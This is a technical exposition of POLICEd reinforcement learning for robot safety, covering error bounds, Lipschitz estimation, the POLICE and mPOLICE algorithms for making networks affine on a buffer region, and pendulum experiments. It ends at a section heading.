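Samples alone can support a statement about most transitions. Suppose the designer fixes the affine function first and then tests it on 1,000 new transitions, drawn independently at random. Because 0.997^1,000 is just under 0.05, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that at most 0.3 per cent of transitions, weighted by how often the sampling would draw them, have a larger error than any in the test. This is weaker than the theorem requires. The policy can produce these transitions far more often than random sampling does. In the example, p never changes during a run, so a run that starts at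 a bad value of p keeps it. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that sampling guarantees of this kind inherently allow some violations.

According to the survey, a Lipschitz assumption can remove the violations even with finitely many samples. A Lipschitz constant is a cap on how fast a function can change: if a function has the constant L, its values at two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points. The error at an untested point is therefore at most the error at the nearest sample plus L times the distance to it. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, use this to bound the error of a learned model over a whole region:

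ε = L·b + e

Here L is a Lipschitz constant of the difference between the true dynamics and the model, b is the largest distance from any point of the region to its nearest sample, and e is the largest error at the samples. In one example from the paper, a linear fit to a one-dimensional system has a largest sampled error of 0.116 and an error bound of 0.186.

In the example, the error of the function 0.34 + a changes with p at a rate of at most 2, so L = 2. Every value of p is within 0.1 of one of the five samples, so b = 0.1. The bound is therefore 2(0.1) + 0.16 = 0.36, which is valid but more than double the sampled error. With fifty evenly spaced samples and the fit that minimizes the worst-case error, b falls to 0.01 and the bound to 0.26, close to the true value of 0.25.

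| Number used as ε | Value | Weakest push it permits | ẏ at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error of the least-squares fit | 0.149 | −0.298 | 0.202 |
| Largest error at five samples | 0.16 | −0.32 | 0.18 |
| Largest error of the best worst-case fit | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Fifty samples with the Lipschitz term | 0.26 | −0.52 | −0.02 |
| Largest error of the least-squares fit | 0.333 | −0.667 | −0.167 |
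| Five samples with the Lipschitz term | 0.36 | −0.72 | −0.22 |

In higher dimensions, the designer has to sample every combination of state and action values. Ten values for each of the pendulum's four state variables and its one action make 100,000 samples. The robot arm on which Bouvier and colleagues also test their method has ten state variables and seven actions, so ten values for each would make 10¹⁷ samples.

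*Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2024) gives a similar bound. It replaces L with the sum of a Lipschitz constant for the true system and one for the model, and adds a constant for the largest measurement error. The two Lipschitz constants are easier to find separately, and an affine model's constant follows from its coefficients. But their sum can be much larger than the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the system and the model. In the example, the action affects the true rate and the model equally, so it cancels in the difference and L is 2, while the sum is about 3.2. The paper contrasts its bound with the usual practice of measuring mean squared error on a test set, which gives only a probabilistic statement about an average.

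Martin and Allgöwer (2020), in *Iterative data-driven inference of nonlinearity measures via successive graph approximation*, use a known Lipschitz constant of the system to work out which outputs are still possible at each untested input. They bound the distance between a linear model and all of these outputs. Their algorithm takes its next sample from the part of the input range where the bound is worst, and they prove that without noise the bound converges to the true value of the nonlinearity measure. If the measurement noise has a known limit, they widen the range of possible outputs by that amount. Their measure divides the error by the size of the input, so a designer could not use its value directly as ε. However, a designer who sampled where the bound is worst would need far fewer runs in a large buffer.

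### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

All these bounds depend on an accurate L, which Martin and Allgöwer note is generally not known beforehand. Physical knowledge sometimes gives an upper bound on L, for instance from the greatest possible mass and force. Estimating L from data can give too low a value, as with ε, because the steepest slope in a sample is at most the steepest slope of the function. In the example, a hundred random pairs of values of p typically give a largest slope of about 1.8 instead of 2.

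Knuth and colleagues correct for this with extreme value theory, the statistics of largest values. They draw many batches of random pairs, record the steepest slope in each batch, and fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end, which they take as their estimate of the true L. They check the fit with a standard statistical test and add a margin so that the result exceeds the true L with a probability the user chooses, such as 97.5 per cent.

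The 97.5 per cent probability applies to the estimate of L, not to individual runs. If the estimate is high enough, ε is valid for every run, but if it is too low, the guarantee no longer holds and any number of runs may fail. The probability is exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches. Passing the statistical test is weak support for the assumed distribution, since it means only that the data did not contradict it. The method needs independent samples and deterministic dynamics. With random noise, two runs from the same state and action can end differently, which makes the measured slope infinite. A jump in the dynamics, such as the cart's bounce at the end of the rail, also rules out a finite L, even though ε remains finite.

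For a two-dimensional system, Knuth and colleagues estimated L from 1,000 samples and obtained ε = 0.215. Under their theory, the system then stays within ε of its planned path, and the largest deviation in their tests was 0.199. For a simulated quadrotor with six state variables and six controls, they used a million samples and obtained a bound of 0.134, while the largest deviation was about 0.01. The bound held in both cases but was far looser for the quadrotor. They could also choose where to trust their model and leave out places where it fitted badly. The designer of a buffer has less freedom, because the buffer must cover the approach to the limit wherever the system might reach it.

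*Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025) addresses a different problem, the stability of large networks of subsystems, that also requires estimating a Lipschitz constant. One of its two estimation methods is correct only in the limit of infinitely many samples, while the other, based on the approach of Knuth and colleagues, gives a confidence level for an estimate from a finite sample.

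### Testing whether a safe affine policy exists

With B, ε and the coefficients of ℓ in hand, the designer can ask whether any affine policy μ(s) = Ds + e would be safe in the buffer. Bouvier and colleagues turn this into a linear program. For a single action with limits a_min and a_max, the task is to find D and e such that at every vertex v of B

Mv + N(Dv + e) + h ≤ −ε

a_min ≤ Dv + e ≤ a_max

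The vertices are known points, so both lines are linear in the unknown entries of D and e. The first line requires ℓ to be at most −ε at the vertices. In the proof of the safety theorem, this intermediate step implied that ẏ ≤ 0 throughout the buffer. The second line requires the policy's actions at the vertices to be admissible, meaning that the motor can supply them. Every action elsewhere in the buffer is a weighted average of these, so it lies between the same limits. With several actions, e becomes a column of numbers and D a matrix, and each action has its own pair of limits. For the cart and pole, the program has 5 unknowns and 48 inequalities.

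In the example, the fit with the smallest worst-case error turns the first line into 0.25 + a ≤ −0.25, or a ≤ −0.5. With actions limited to ±0.6, the program has a solution. With the least-squares fit and ε = 1/3, the first line requires a ≤ −0.667 at every vertex, which is outside the action limits, so the program has no solution even though the constant policy a = −0.5 is safe. Infeasibility therefore means that no policy can pass with this ℓ and ε, but a safe policy may still exist. Before giving up or installing a stronger motor, the designer should centre the errors of the fit, collect more samples to tighten the bound, or shrink the buffer.

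A simpler test than the program can determine whether any affine policy passes. The action enters ℓ only through the term Na, and N is the same in every state, so the admissible action that minimizes Na is the best choice at every vertex. If any affine policy passes, the constant policy that always returns this action passes too. The designer only has to add the largest value of Ms + h in the buffer to the smallest admissible value of Na and check whether the sum is at most −ε. In the example, the sum is 0.25 − 0.6 = −0.35, which passes because it is 0.1 below −ε.

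Finding the largest value of Ms over a box only requires setting each state variable separately to whichever end of its range contributes more. With twenty variables, this takes twenty comparisons, while listing the vertices would mean checking about a million of them. The linear program is still useful for choosing among the policies that pass, for example to find the one that pushes least hard.

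### Why clipping the actions is not enough

The admissibility condition is necessary because a motor cuts off commands above its maximum, which puts a kink in the policy, and the corner argument does not allow for kinks. Suppose that ẏ = a − 1.2p, with p between 0 and 1, and that the network's output in the buffer is −0.1 + 2.8p. The system is exactly affine, so ε = 0. At p = 1 the network outputs 2.7, but the motor delivers only its maximum of 0.6. The measured rates at the corners are then −0.1 at p = 0 and −0.6 at p = 1, so the policy appears to pass. At p = 0.25, however, the network outputs 0.6, the motor delivers it in full, and y rises at 0.3 per second.

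The admissibility condition rejects this policy because 2.7 is not an available action. With a single motor, a cut-off at the other end of the range, where the network's output is a stronger push away from the limit than the motor can give, would do no harm. The delivered action is then a convex function of the state, so if the measured rates at the vertices are low enough, the rates between them are too. With several motors, the designer would have to examine each combination, so it is simpler to require admissible outputs at every vertex.

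### Two conditions that are not equivalent

If a policy meets the repulsion condition, with measured rates of at most −2ε at the vertices, then ℓ is at most −ε there and the policy solves the linear program. Bouvier and colleagues prove this, but their proposition introducing the program claims that solving it is equivalent to finding an admissible policy that satisfies the safety theorem. That equivalence fails because a policy can solve the program without meeting the repulsion condition.

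The system with the reversed bulge, ẏ = a − 2p(1 − p), is a counterexample. As before, ε is 0.25 and the repulsion condition requires a ≤ −0.5. The best affine approximation is a − 0.25, so the program requires only a − 0.25 ≤ −0.25, or a ≤ 0. The constant policy a = 0 solves the program and is safe. If the motor's range is ±0.4, the program still has a solution, but no admissible policy meets the repulsion condition. No smaller ε is valid for this system, so a better estimate of ε would not help.

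The two conditions differ because the repulsion condition always allows for measured rates ε below ℓ at the vertices. In the original example, the measured rates at the vertices are ε below ℓ, so the two conditions agree. With the reversed bulge, the measured rates there are ε above ℓ, so the allowance is unnecessary.

The published algorithm trains the policy until the repulsion condition holds at every vertex. With the reversed bulge and a range of ±0.4, the linear program would indicate that a safe policy exists, but training would never meet its stopping condition. To check in advance that some policy can meet the repulsion condition, the designer can replace −ε in the program with −3ε. The measured rates exceed ℓ by at most ε, so a policy that satisfies the stricter program has measured rates of at most −2ε. The test is cautious, because a policy may meet the repulsion condition even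 if no policy reaches −3ε.

The alternative is to drop the repulsion condition and certify the trained policy with the program's two inequalities. These are sufficient for safety in the buffer, and every admissible policy that meets the repulsion condition satisfies them, as do some that fail it. They also remove the need for runs from 2ⁿ vertices, because ℓ(s, Ds + e) is a known affine function and finding its maximum over a box takes only n comparisons. However, the designer has to know the coefficients M, N and h, and ε has to be valid for the affine function with those coefficients, whereas the repulsion condition requires only that some affine function fits within ε. The coefficients are normally available, because ε is usually estimated from a fit. The runs are still worth making when there are few enough vertices, because a measured rate far from the predicted one exposes a mistake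 in the fit.

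## Making a neural network affine on a chosen region

The vertex check requires a policy that is affine on the whole buffer, and ordinary training does not produce one. A ReLU network is affine only on separate pieces of its input space, and the trained weights determine where the borders between these pieces lie. The POLICE algorithm of Balestriero and LeCun moves these borders out of the buffer and keeps them out while training continues.

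Each border comes from one neuron. A first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b computes its pre-activation, z = w·s + b, and is active where z is positive. Changing b shifts the border z = 0 without rotating it, so a large enough change always moves the border out of the buffer.

### Shifting the biases layer by layer

For each layer in turn, POLICE takes four steps:

1. Compute every neuron's pre-activation at every vertex of the buffer.
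2. Take a majority vote for each neuron. If z is positive at half of the vertices or more, the neuron will be on throughout the buffer, and otherwise off.
3. Shift the neuron's bias by just enough that no vertex is on the wrong side.
4. Pass the vertices through the shifted layer, and use the results as the vertices for the next layer.

Take a buffer with four vertices and two neurons, A and B.

| | Vertex 1 | Vertex 2 | Vertex 3 | Vertex 4 | Vote | Shift |
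|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A before | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 | on | +0.3 |
| A after | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | | |
| B before | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | off | −0.4 |
| B after | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.5 | | |

Neuron A now passes 0.8, 0.5, 0 and 0.4 to the next layer, and neuron B passes four zeros.

If each first-layer pre-activation has the same sign at every vertex of the buffer, it has that sign throughout the buffer, by the corner argument. The layer's output is therefore affine on the buffer, and the same argument applies to the next layer. The output layer has no ReLU, so it needs no shift.

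The two-neuron network that broke the cart's speed limit between x = 0 and x = 2 shows the effect. Its force was

a = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1) − 1

The neuron with the threshold at x = 1 has pre-activations of −1 and +1 at the two ends. A tie counts as on, so POLICE raises its bias by 1, and on this stretch the network becomes a = −1 − 2x. The cart now brakes everywhere between 0 and 2. If a tie counted as off, the network would become a = 2x − 1, which is unsafe, but checking the corner at x = 2 would reveal this because the force there would be +3. POLICE makes the corner values a reliable test of whether the policy is safe, but it does not make the policy safe.

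### Training with the shifts in place

Every training update changes the weights and can move the borders back into the buffer, so the program recomputes the shifts for each batch of data. This keeps the network affine on the buffer throughout training. The shifts are functions of the weights, built from maxima and ReLUs, so they have a gradient almost everywhere and the network can still be trained by ordinary gradient descent.

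While a neuron's shift is active, its own bias has no effect. The worst vertex for neuron A is vertex 3, so its shifted pre-activation is

w·s + b − (w·v₃ + b) = w·(s − v₃)

The bias cancels, so its gradient is zero. The border still passes through vertex 3, though training can rotate it about that point by changing w. If the vote changes, the border jumps to the other side of the buffer. For neuron A, the shift would go from +0.3 to −0.5, and the network's output could change abruptly between two updates.

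The majority vote does not always give the smaller shift. With pre-activations of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.9, the vote is "on" and the shift is +0.9, while switching the neuron off would need a shift of only −0.1. Balestriero and LeCun call the vote an arbitrary choice and suggest using the sizes of the pre-activations instead.

After training, the designer runs the procedure once more on the vertices and adds the final shifts to the stored biases. The result is an ordinary network that has the same number of weights and computes an action as fast as before. Each shifted neuron's border passes exactly through a vertex of the region, and rounding can leave that vertex slightly on the wrong side, so a small extra shift is a sensible precaution.

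A shifted bias applies to every input, including those far from the buffer. In the cart example, the force at every position beyond x = 1 drops by 4 newtons, so at x = 3, outside the stretch, it goes from −3 to −7. Because the shifts are in place during training, the other weights can adapt to such side effects, which they could not do if a designer applied POLICE only to a finished network. The original paper's evidence consists of plots of two-dimensional classification and regression tasks. The constrained networks follow their targets closely in these plots, but it is hard to judge from them how well the adaptation works.

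### The cost in training time

Balestriero and LeCun timed one forward and one backward pass with and without POLICE, averaging over 1,024 runs with batches of 1,024 samples. The region was a simplex, which has one more vertex than the network has inputs.

| Inputs | Vertices | Depth | Neurons per layer | Slow-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 256 | 4.5 times |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 64 | 5.7 times |
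| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4,096 | 1.4 times |
| 784 | 785 | 2 | 1,024 | 5.5 times |
| 784 | 785 | 8 | 1,024 | 6.6 times |
| 3,072 | 3,073 | 6 | 4,096 | 3.9 times |

Three extra vertices add almost no arithmetic to a batch of 1,024 samples, so the slow-down for the small networks probably comes from the fixed time needed to launch more operations. That would also explain why the slow-down falls to a factor of 1.4 for the widest network with two inputs. Balestriero and LeCun describe their code as naive and expect the slow-down to shrink.

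These figures do not apply to a box-shaped buffer with twenty state variables, because the program would have to pass about a million vertices through the network for every batch.

If the buffer is a box, the designer can avoid listing its vertices, although the published algorithm does not do this. Once POLICE has adjusted the earlier layers, each pre-activation in the next layer is an affine function G·s + h on the buffer. Finding its extreme values over the box takes only n comparisons, as for ℓ in the feasibility test. The program can carry G and h from layer to layer instead of the vertices, and choose the sign from the value at the centre of the box. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to n.

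### Equal patterns are sufficient but not necessary

Balestriero and LeCun state a theorem that a network is affine on a region if and only if the pre-activations have the same signs at all its vertices, in every layer. Their proof shows only that equal signs are sufficient, and the other half of the claim is false. The network

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

equals x everywhere. It is affine on the interval from −1 to 1, although both of its neurons change state at x = 0.

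This error does not affect safety, which requires only that the condition be sufficient, but it means that POLICE can alter a network that was already affine. Both neurons in this example have a tie, so both biases rise by 1, and on the interval the network becomes (x + 1) − (1 − x) = 2x. Training would have to undo the change. The algorithm therefore does not make the smallest change that would achieve its purpose, although the full name of POLICE includes the words "provably optimal".

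### Tanh outputs and other smooth functions

Many reinforcement learning programs pass a policy's output through tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1 and so keeps the action within the motor's limits. Tanh is curved, so the action is not affine in the state even if the input to tanh is.

Suppose that ẏ = a − p, with p between 0 and 1, and that the policy is a = tanh(2p). The system is exactly affine, so ε = 0. ẏ is 0 at p = 0 and about −0.04 at p = 1, so the policy passes the vertex check. At p = 0.5, however, y rises at 0.26 per second.

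Curvature in one direction is harmless, as with a motor's cut-off. Tanh is convex for negative inputs, so if a more negative action lowers ẏ, the policy can keep its tanh output as long as the input to tanh is zero or less at every vertex. The designer has to check this condition as well as the measured rates.

It is usually simpler to replace tanh. Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, add two ReLU layers that cut the output off exactly at the motor's limits and leave every value between them unchanged:

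max(0, a_max − a_min − max(0, a_max − a)) + a_min

The network stays piecewise affine. POLICE should not shift the biases of these two layers, since that could change the limits. The outputs at the vertices must still lie within the limits so that the cut-off doesn't create a kink in the buffer.

Smooth functions inside the network cause the same difficulty at every layer, and Balestriero and LeCun leave them to future work. A designer can treat the curvature as another approximation error. If the action differs from some affine function of the state by at most η over the buffer, and N is the coefficient of the action in the affine approximation of ẏ, the rates at the vertices must be at most −2(ε + |N|η). In the tanh example η is about 0.14, so the required rate is about −0.28. Finding a valid η for a large network is difficult because it requires a proof about the network over the whole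 buffer, which POLICE was meant to avoid.

### Transformers and diffusion policies

Current robot policies often use transformers, the architecture of large language models. A transformer's attention layers compute weights from the input and multiply them by other quantities computed from the same input. This product is not affine even when every neuron's on-off state is fixed, and shifting biases cannot make it affine. The same is true of the normalisation layers, because they divide by a quantity that depends on the input.

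A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it into an action through repeated passes of a network, so the same state can lead to different actions. The safety theorem assumes a single affine function of the state. A second problem is that *Diffusion Policy*, which the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) cites, acts on camera images, while the buffer is a polytope of physical states. No short list of vertices describes the images that a robot could receive in those states.

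POLICE therefore suits small feedforward networks that take the measured state as input. It requires ReLU or similar activation functions, which Bouvier and colleagues consider a minor restriction because ReLU is the most common choice. That view is reasonable for the networks they train, which have three layers of 128 neurons in their space-shuttle simulation, but not for policies built on transformers or diffusion.

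### Several regions at once

The pole can fall to either side, so each limit needs its own buffer, for instance the angles from 0.1 to 0.2 radians and from −0.2 to −0.1. POLICE handles only one region. Applying it to the two buffers in turn fails, because the shifts for the second can move borders back into the first. Applying it to all the vertices as a single set gives both buffers the same activation pattern, which has the unwanted effect of making the network affine everywhere between them as well.

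The states that share an activation pattern form a convex region, so if both buffers share one pattern, their convex hull, the smallest convex set that includes both, shares it too. For the pole, the hull covers all angles between −0.2 and 0.2, so the policy would be affine over the whole range in which the pole counts as upright.

*mPOLICE* (Ataei, Cheong and Butscher, 2025) avoids this by giving each region its own pattern of signs. It chooses a sign for each neuron in each region, either by majority vote or from the average pre-activation over the region's vertices. If two regions get the same signs throughout the network, the algorithm flips a few signs for one of them, usually at neurons whose pre-activations are close to zero. Choosing the best signs and weights together is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in reasonable time, so the algorithm fixes the signs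 first and then adjusts the weights.

Shifting the biases is no longer enough. Ataei and colleagues give the example of a neuron z = wx + b with w > 0 that should be on for x between 0 and 1 and off for x between 2 and 3. The neuron is on at x = 0 only if b ≥ 0, and off at x = 3 only if b ≤ −3w, which is negative. No bias satisfies both conditions, because a neuron with a positive weight can only switch from off to on as x increases.

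mPOLICE therefore changes the weights as well. Layer by layer, it looks for the smallest changes Δw and Δb that put every region on its assigned side:

minimise ‖Δw‖² + (Δb)², subject to sign·((w + Δw)·v + b + Δb) ≥ δ at every vertex v of every region

Here sign is +1 or −1, and δ is a margin of zero or more. The constraints are linear in the unknowns and the objective is quadratic, so this is a quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably. If the neuron in the example starts with w = 1 and b = 0, and δ = 0.1, the solution is w = −0.2 and b = 0.3. The pre-activation is then 0.1 at x = 1 and −0.1 at x = 2, so the border lies halfway between the regions.

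The margin δ should be positive, because with δ = 0 the smallest change in this example sets both w and b to zero. The neuron's pre-activation is then zero everywhere, which satisfies every constraint without separating the regions. Some on/off assignments are impossible for any choice of weights. A first-layer neuron cannot be on for x between 0 and 1, off between 2 and 3, and on again between 4 and 5, because an affine function of x changes sign at most once.

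### Experiments with mPOLICE

In a classification task with two spiral arms, Ataei and colleagues first trained a network with one layer of 32 neurons for 30 epochs (passes through the data) without constraints. They then enforced affine behaviour in two squares after every epoch. The loss jumped at the first enforcement and then fell steadily. By the end of training, no border crossed either square.

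Another experiment also constrained the values inside the regions. A network learned sin(x), but its output had to equal sin(π/3), about 0.87, for x between π/3 and 3π/4, and be at most −0.5 for x between 4π/3 and 7π/4. It trained for 1,000 epochs without these constraints, then for up to 200 more with them enforced.

| | Before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.0044 | 0.0072 |
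| Constraint violation | 0.0260 | 0.0008 |
| Time for the step | 46.9 seconds | 14.1 seconds |

The error outside the constrained intervals rose by about 64 per cent, which suggests that the constraints reduced the network's flexibility. The violation did not reach zero because mPOLICE enforces only the affine shape exactly. It uses a penalty at the vertices to bring the outputs within a chosen tolerance of the required values. To enforce a safety limit, the designer would have to keep training until the inequality held at every vertex, or train toward a slightly stricter limit than the real one.

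mPOLICE also differs from POLICE in when it enforces affinity. It corrects the weights only at intervals, for example every 50 epochs in a 3,000-epoch regression task. Between corrections the regions may not be affine, and a correction can change the actions at the vertices. The final vertex check therefore has to come after the final correction.

Enforcement added roughly 5 to 25 per cent to total training time in the classification and regression examples, and did not slow the finished network. The added time looks smaller than with POLICE largely because mPOLICE runs much less often. Ataei and colleagues timed single corrections only for networks with 2 to 8 layers of 8 to 64 neurons and two regions with 8 to 64 vertices each. Correction time grew roughly in proportion to the number of vertices but rose steeply with depth. None of their experiments involves a controller, and they name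 reinforcement learning as future work.

### Walls that meet

mPOLICE assumes that the regions are disjoint, which holds for the pole's two limits but not for the walls of a room. Suppose a robot at position (x, z) must stay to the left of a wall at x = 1 and below a wall at z = 1, with a buffer 0.1 wide along each. The buffers overlap in a square in the corner, where both coordinates are between 0.9 and 1.

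If the policy is affine on each buffer, the two affine functions must agree on this square. Their difference is then an affine function that is zero at three points not on one line, so it is zero everywhere, and the policy must be the same affine function on both buffers. In n dimensions the same argument needs n + 1 points in general position, which any full-dimensional overlap contains. Using a different activation pattern on each buffer does not remove this constraint, because the two affine functions must still agree on the overlap.

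In a rectangular room, each wall's buffer overlaps its neighbours, so the policy must use the same affine function near all four walls. A single function can still be safe. If the action sets the robot's velocity, a policy that steers towards the centre at a speed proportional to the robot's distance from it moves the robot away from any wall it is near. But the designer cannot use different control laws near different walls, even where the task calls for it.

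Cutting the corner square along its diagonal, like the corner of a picture frame, gives the designer more freedom, because the two pieces then share only an edge and their affine functions need to agree only there. In the corner, each function must satisfy the inequalities for both walls, which the designer can check at the three vertices of each half-square.

An experiment by Ataei and colleagues suggests that a network can represent such a joint. They approximated a non-convex region with two squares separated by a gap of about ten times the computer's rounding error. They argue that the state of a system that moves in time steps will jump over a gap this narrow. The margin δ has to be practically zero here, because a larger one would need enormous weights.

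### Matching a linear law near an equilibrium

Control engineers had other reasons to want a network that is affine in some regions, such as near an equilibrium, a state where the system can rest. The standard controller there is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the linear law that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort for a linear model of the system. A network can imitate a good controller closely and still fail near the equilibrium. In *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021) found that some networks with high test accuracy did not stabilise the system, and proposed designs that approximate an LQR locally.

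Karg and Lucia modify a trained ReLU network so that it exactly matches the LQR law on the affine piece that contains the equilibrium. On this piece, the hidden layers reduce to a known affine map of the state. Karg and Lucia solve for the output weights that turn this map into the LQR law while changing the original weights as little as possible. The pieces stay where they are because their borders depend only on the hidden layers. In a test with two state variables and ten hidden neurons, the system followed almost the same path under the original and modified networks, but it settled exactly at the equilibrium only under the modified one.

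This method sets the affine function but doesn't control the region where it applies, so it could be combined with POLICE, which sets the region and leaves the function to training. After POLICE has made the hidden layers affine on the buffer, the designer could solve for output weights that produce a safe law, such as one found by the linear program in the previous section. This is possible for any chosen law if the last hidden layer's affine map preserves all n dimensions of the state, which requires at least n neurons that are on. The new output weights would also change the policy outside the buffer, so the hidden layers would need some retraining, and the designer would have to solve for the output weights again after each update.

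In *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* (2022), Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues make smooth networks match the LQR at the equilibrium. They subtract the network's own value and slope at that point and add the LQR law, so the policy has the LQR's slope there however badly the network was trained. This guarantees stability in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium. But the policy is not affine on any region, so a vertex check doesn't apply to it.

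### Training for larger affine pieces

Training can also enlarge the affine pieces without fixing their position. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, add penalties for training points that lie too close to the border of their affine piece or to the boundary between two classes. Their networks classify images, and larger pieces make it easier to prove that a small change to an image cannot alter the predicted class.

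In a test on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, a verification program with a limit of two minutes per image ran for almost 2,000 minutes on a conventionally trained network and certified about 1 per cent of the images. When the penalty was used in training, the program took 35 to 79 minutes and certified at least 99.3 per cent. Other kinds of robust training have a similar effect. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports that in robustly trained networks, a significant fraction of the neurons provably stay on or stay off for all small changes to an image.

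This kind of penalty does not guarantee that a given buffer lies inside one piece. But if it leaves only a few pieces in the buffer, checking the corners of every piece becomes practical.

### Switching to a fixed affine law

The most direct method is to use the network outside the buffer and a separate affine law inside it. Balestriero and LeCun reject this because the output would jump at the edge of the region. For a controller, the jump is more a practical nuisance than a danger. Take the system ẏ = 2p(1 − p) + a at p = 0, with a buffer from y = 0.8 to y = 1 and time steps of 0.1 seconds. If the network returns 0.6 below the buffer and the affine law returns −0.5 inside it, a run that starts at 0.76 moves to 0.82, then 0.77, then 0.83, and the motor reverses at almost every step. y stays well below the limit, but the reversals wear out the motor and make the controller worse at its task.

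A gradual transition removes the jump. In a strip just below the buffer, say from y = 0.7 to y = 0.8, the designer can mix the two actions:

a = λ(Ds + e) + (1 − λ)·μ(s), where λ = (y − 0.7)/0.1

The share λ is 0 below the strip and 1 in the buffer. The combined policy is continuous if the network is, and exactly affine in the buffer. D and e can be fixed or trained along with the network. Balestriero and LeCun do not compare POLICE with this alternative. It needs no vertices during training and does not restrict the network, so it would work with a tanh output, a transformer or a diffusion policy, as long as the robot also measures the state directly. In discrete time the safety theorem still applies, because outside the buffer its proof uses only the size of a single step. Several disjoint buffers can each have their own law, but overlapping buffers lead to the same conflict as before.

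POLICE has the advantage over a blended policy that the finished policy is a single ordinary network with no extra logic at run time. POLICE also lets training determine the shape of the transition instead of prescribing a strip. The published experiments don't show whether this improves task performance, because they compare POLICEd policies with unconstrained networks and other safe-learning methods but not with a blended policy.

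## Training the policy and what the experiments showed

POLICE makes the policy affine on the buffer, but training still has to find a slope and offset that push the state away from the limit at every vertex, while the policy as a whole performs its task. Ordinary reinforcement learning does little to produce this push, because a competent policy stays away from the limit and training yields almost no data from the buffer.

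### Two alternating phases

Bouvier and colleagues therefore alternate between ordinary training and a constraint phase. In ordinary training, most episodes start from the task's usual starting state and some from a random state in the buffer. Ordinary training continues until the reward reaches a chosen threshold.

The constraint phase then places the system at the vertices of the buffer, runs one time step from each, and tests the repulsion condition. If a step fails the test, the program adds it to the training data with a negative reward. Steps that pass are left out. After several rounds, ordinary training resumes. The phases alternate until the condition holds at every vertex and the policy earns the maximum reward.

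The constraint phase relies on penalties because the dynamics are a black box, so the training program has to try actions and learn from the results. If it had the equations of motion, it could calculate how changing the network's weights would alter ẏ at a vertex and adjust the weights directly.

Correcting the action at one vertex also changes the actions at the others, since a single affine function produces them all. For the cart and pole, this function has five coefficients and the buffer has 16 vertices. The corrections needed at different vertices are largely compatible, because under the affine approximation of the dynamics the same action is best at all of them. It is harder to reconcile the constraint with the task. Bouvier and colleagues note in their pseudocode that updates for reward often make the policy worse at satisfying the constraint, and vice versa.

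The pseudocode also has an error in its outer loop, which continues only while the reward is too low *and* the repulsion condition fails, so it stops as soon as either goal is met. The constraint phase ends only when the condition holds, so the printed program would run each phase at most once. It could then return a policy that passes the vertex check but no longer performs its task well. Replacing "and" with "or" gives the procedure the text describes.

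Repeated testing does not weaken the vertex check, which involves no chance because the simulator is deterministic and the list of vertices is fixed. By contrast, a policy tested on random episodes until it passes may pass by luck.

### Making training easier

Forcing a network to be affine on a large region from the start slows its learning, so Bouvier and colleagues begin with a buffer of size zero and enlarge it in steps once the reward reaches a threshold. The final check has to use the full buffer, because in discrete time the state could jump over a narrower one.

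They typically start one training episode in ten inside the buffer. When an algorithm also trains a critic (a second network that estimates future reward), they apply POLICE only to the policy network.

They subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever the network outputs an action beyond the motor's limits. This avoids the curvature of a tanh output and the kinks of a clipped one. They report that the penalty worked well in all their experiments. But it doesn't guarantee that the actions stay within the limits, so the final check should cover the actions at the vertices as well as the rates.

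The designer also has to decide what the simulator does when the policy breaks the constraint. The simulator can let the episode continue, end it, or block the forbidden step and leave the system in its last permitted state, with a penalty in each case. Bouvier and colleagues end the episode in the pendulum experiment and block the step in the arm experiment.

These aids do not guarantee that reinforcement learning will find a safe affine policy, even when the linear program shows that one exists. Bouvier (2024) reports in the blog post *An Overview of "POLICEd RL"* that this was not an issue in the group's experiments. If training does fail to find one, the designer can set the output weights to match the linear program's solution.

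The policy can also break the constraint many times during training, which is a reason to train it in simulation. Bouvier and colleagues list safety during training as future work in their paper on higher relative degrees.

### The pendulum experiment

In the pendulum experiment, the pole's angular velocity must satisfy θ̇ ≤ 0 while the pole leans between 0.1 and 0.2 radians. The constrained output is therefore y = θ̇, its limit is 0, and the repulsion condition applies to the angular acceleration θ̈.

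Bouvier and colleagues sampled actions of magnitude up to 1 and found that θ̇ could rise by about 1.03 radians per second in one 0.02-second time step, so they made the buffer run from θ̇ = −1.03 to θ̇ = 0. A least-squares fit inside the buffer gave ε ≈ 0.7, but they do not say whether this is the largest error in the sample or an average.

The experiments compared a POLICEd policy with a baseline, an ordinary network. Both were trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Both went through the same two phases with the same penalties, so the comparison isolates the effect of making the policy affine. The published curves average five runs.

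Both policies reached the maximum reward of 1,000. The POLICEd policy also met the repulsion condition over the whole buffer by episode 1,180, when training stopped. The baseline never met the condition, and its reward dropped sharply during the constraint phase. One plausible reason is that penalties at 16 vertices constrain an affine function throughout the buffer, while an ordinary network can satisfy the condition at the vertices and still violate it between them.

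The baseline's failure to meet the condition does not prove that it was unsafe. According to Bouvier, the experiment measured the share of the buffer in which θ̈ ≤ −2ε. Safety requires only θ̈ ≤ 0 there. A state where θ̈ = −0.5 therefore counts as a failure even though the pole is accelerating in the right direction.

### Which threshold the pendulum policy met

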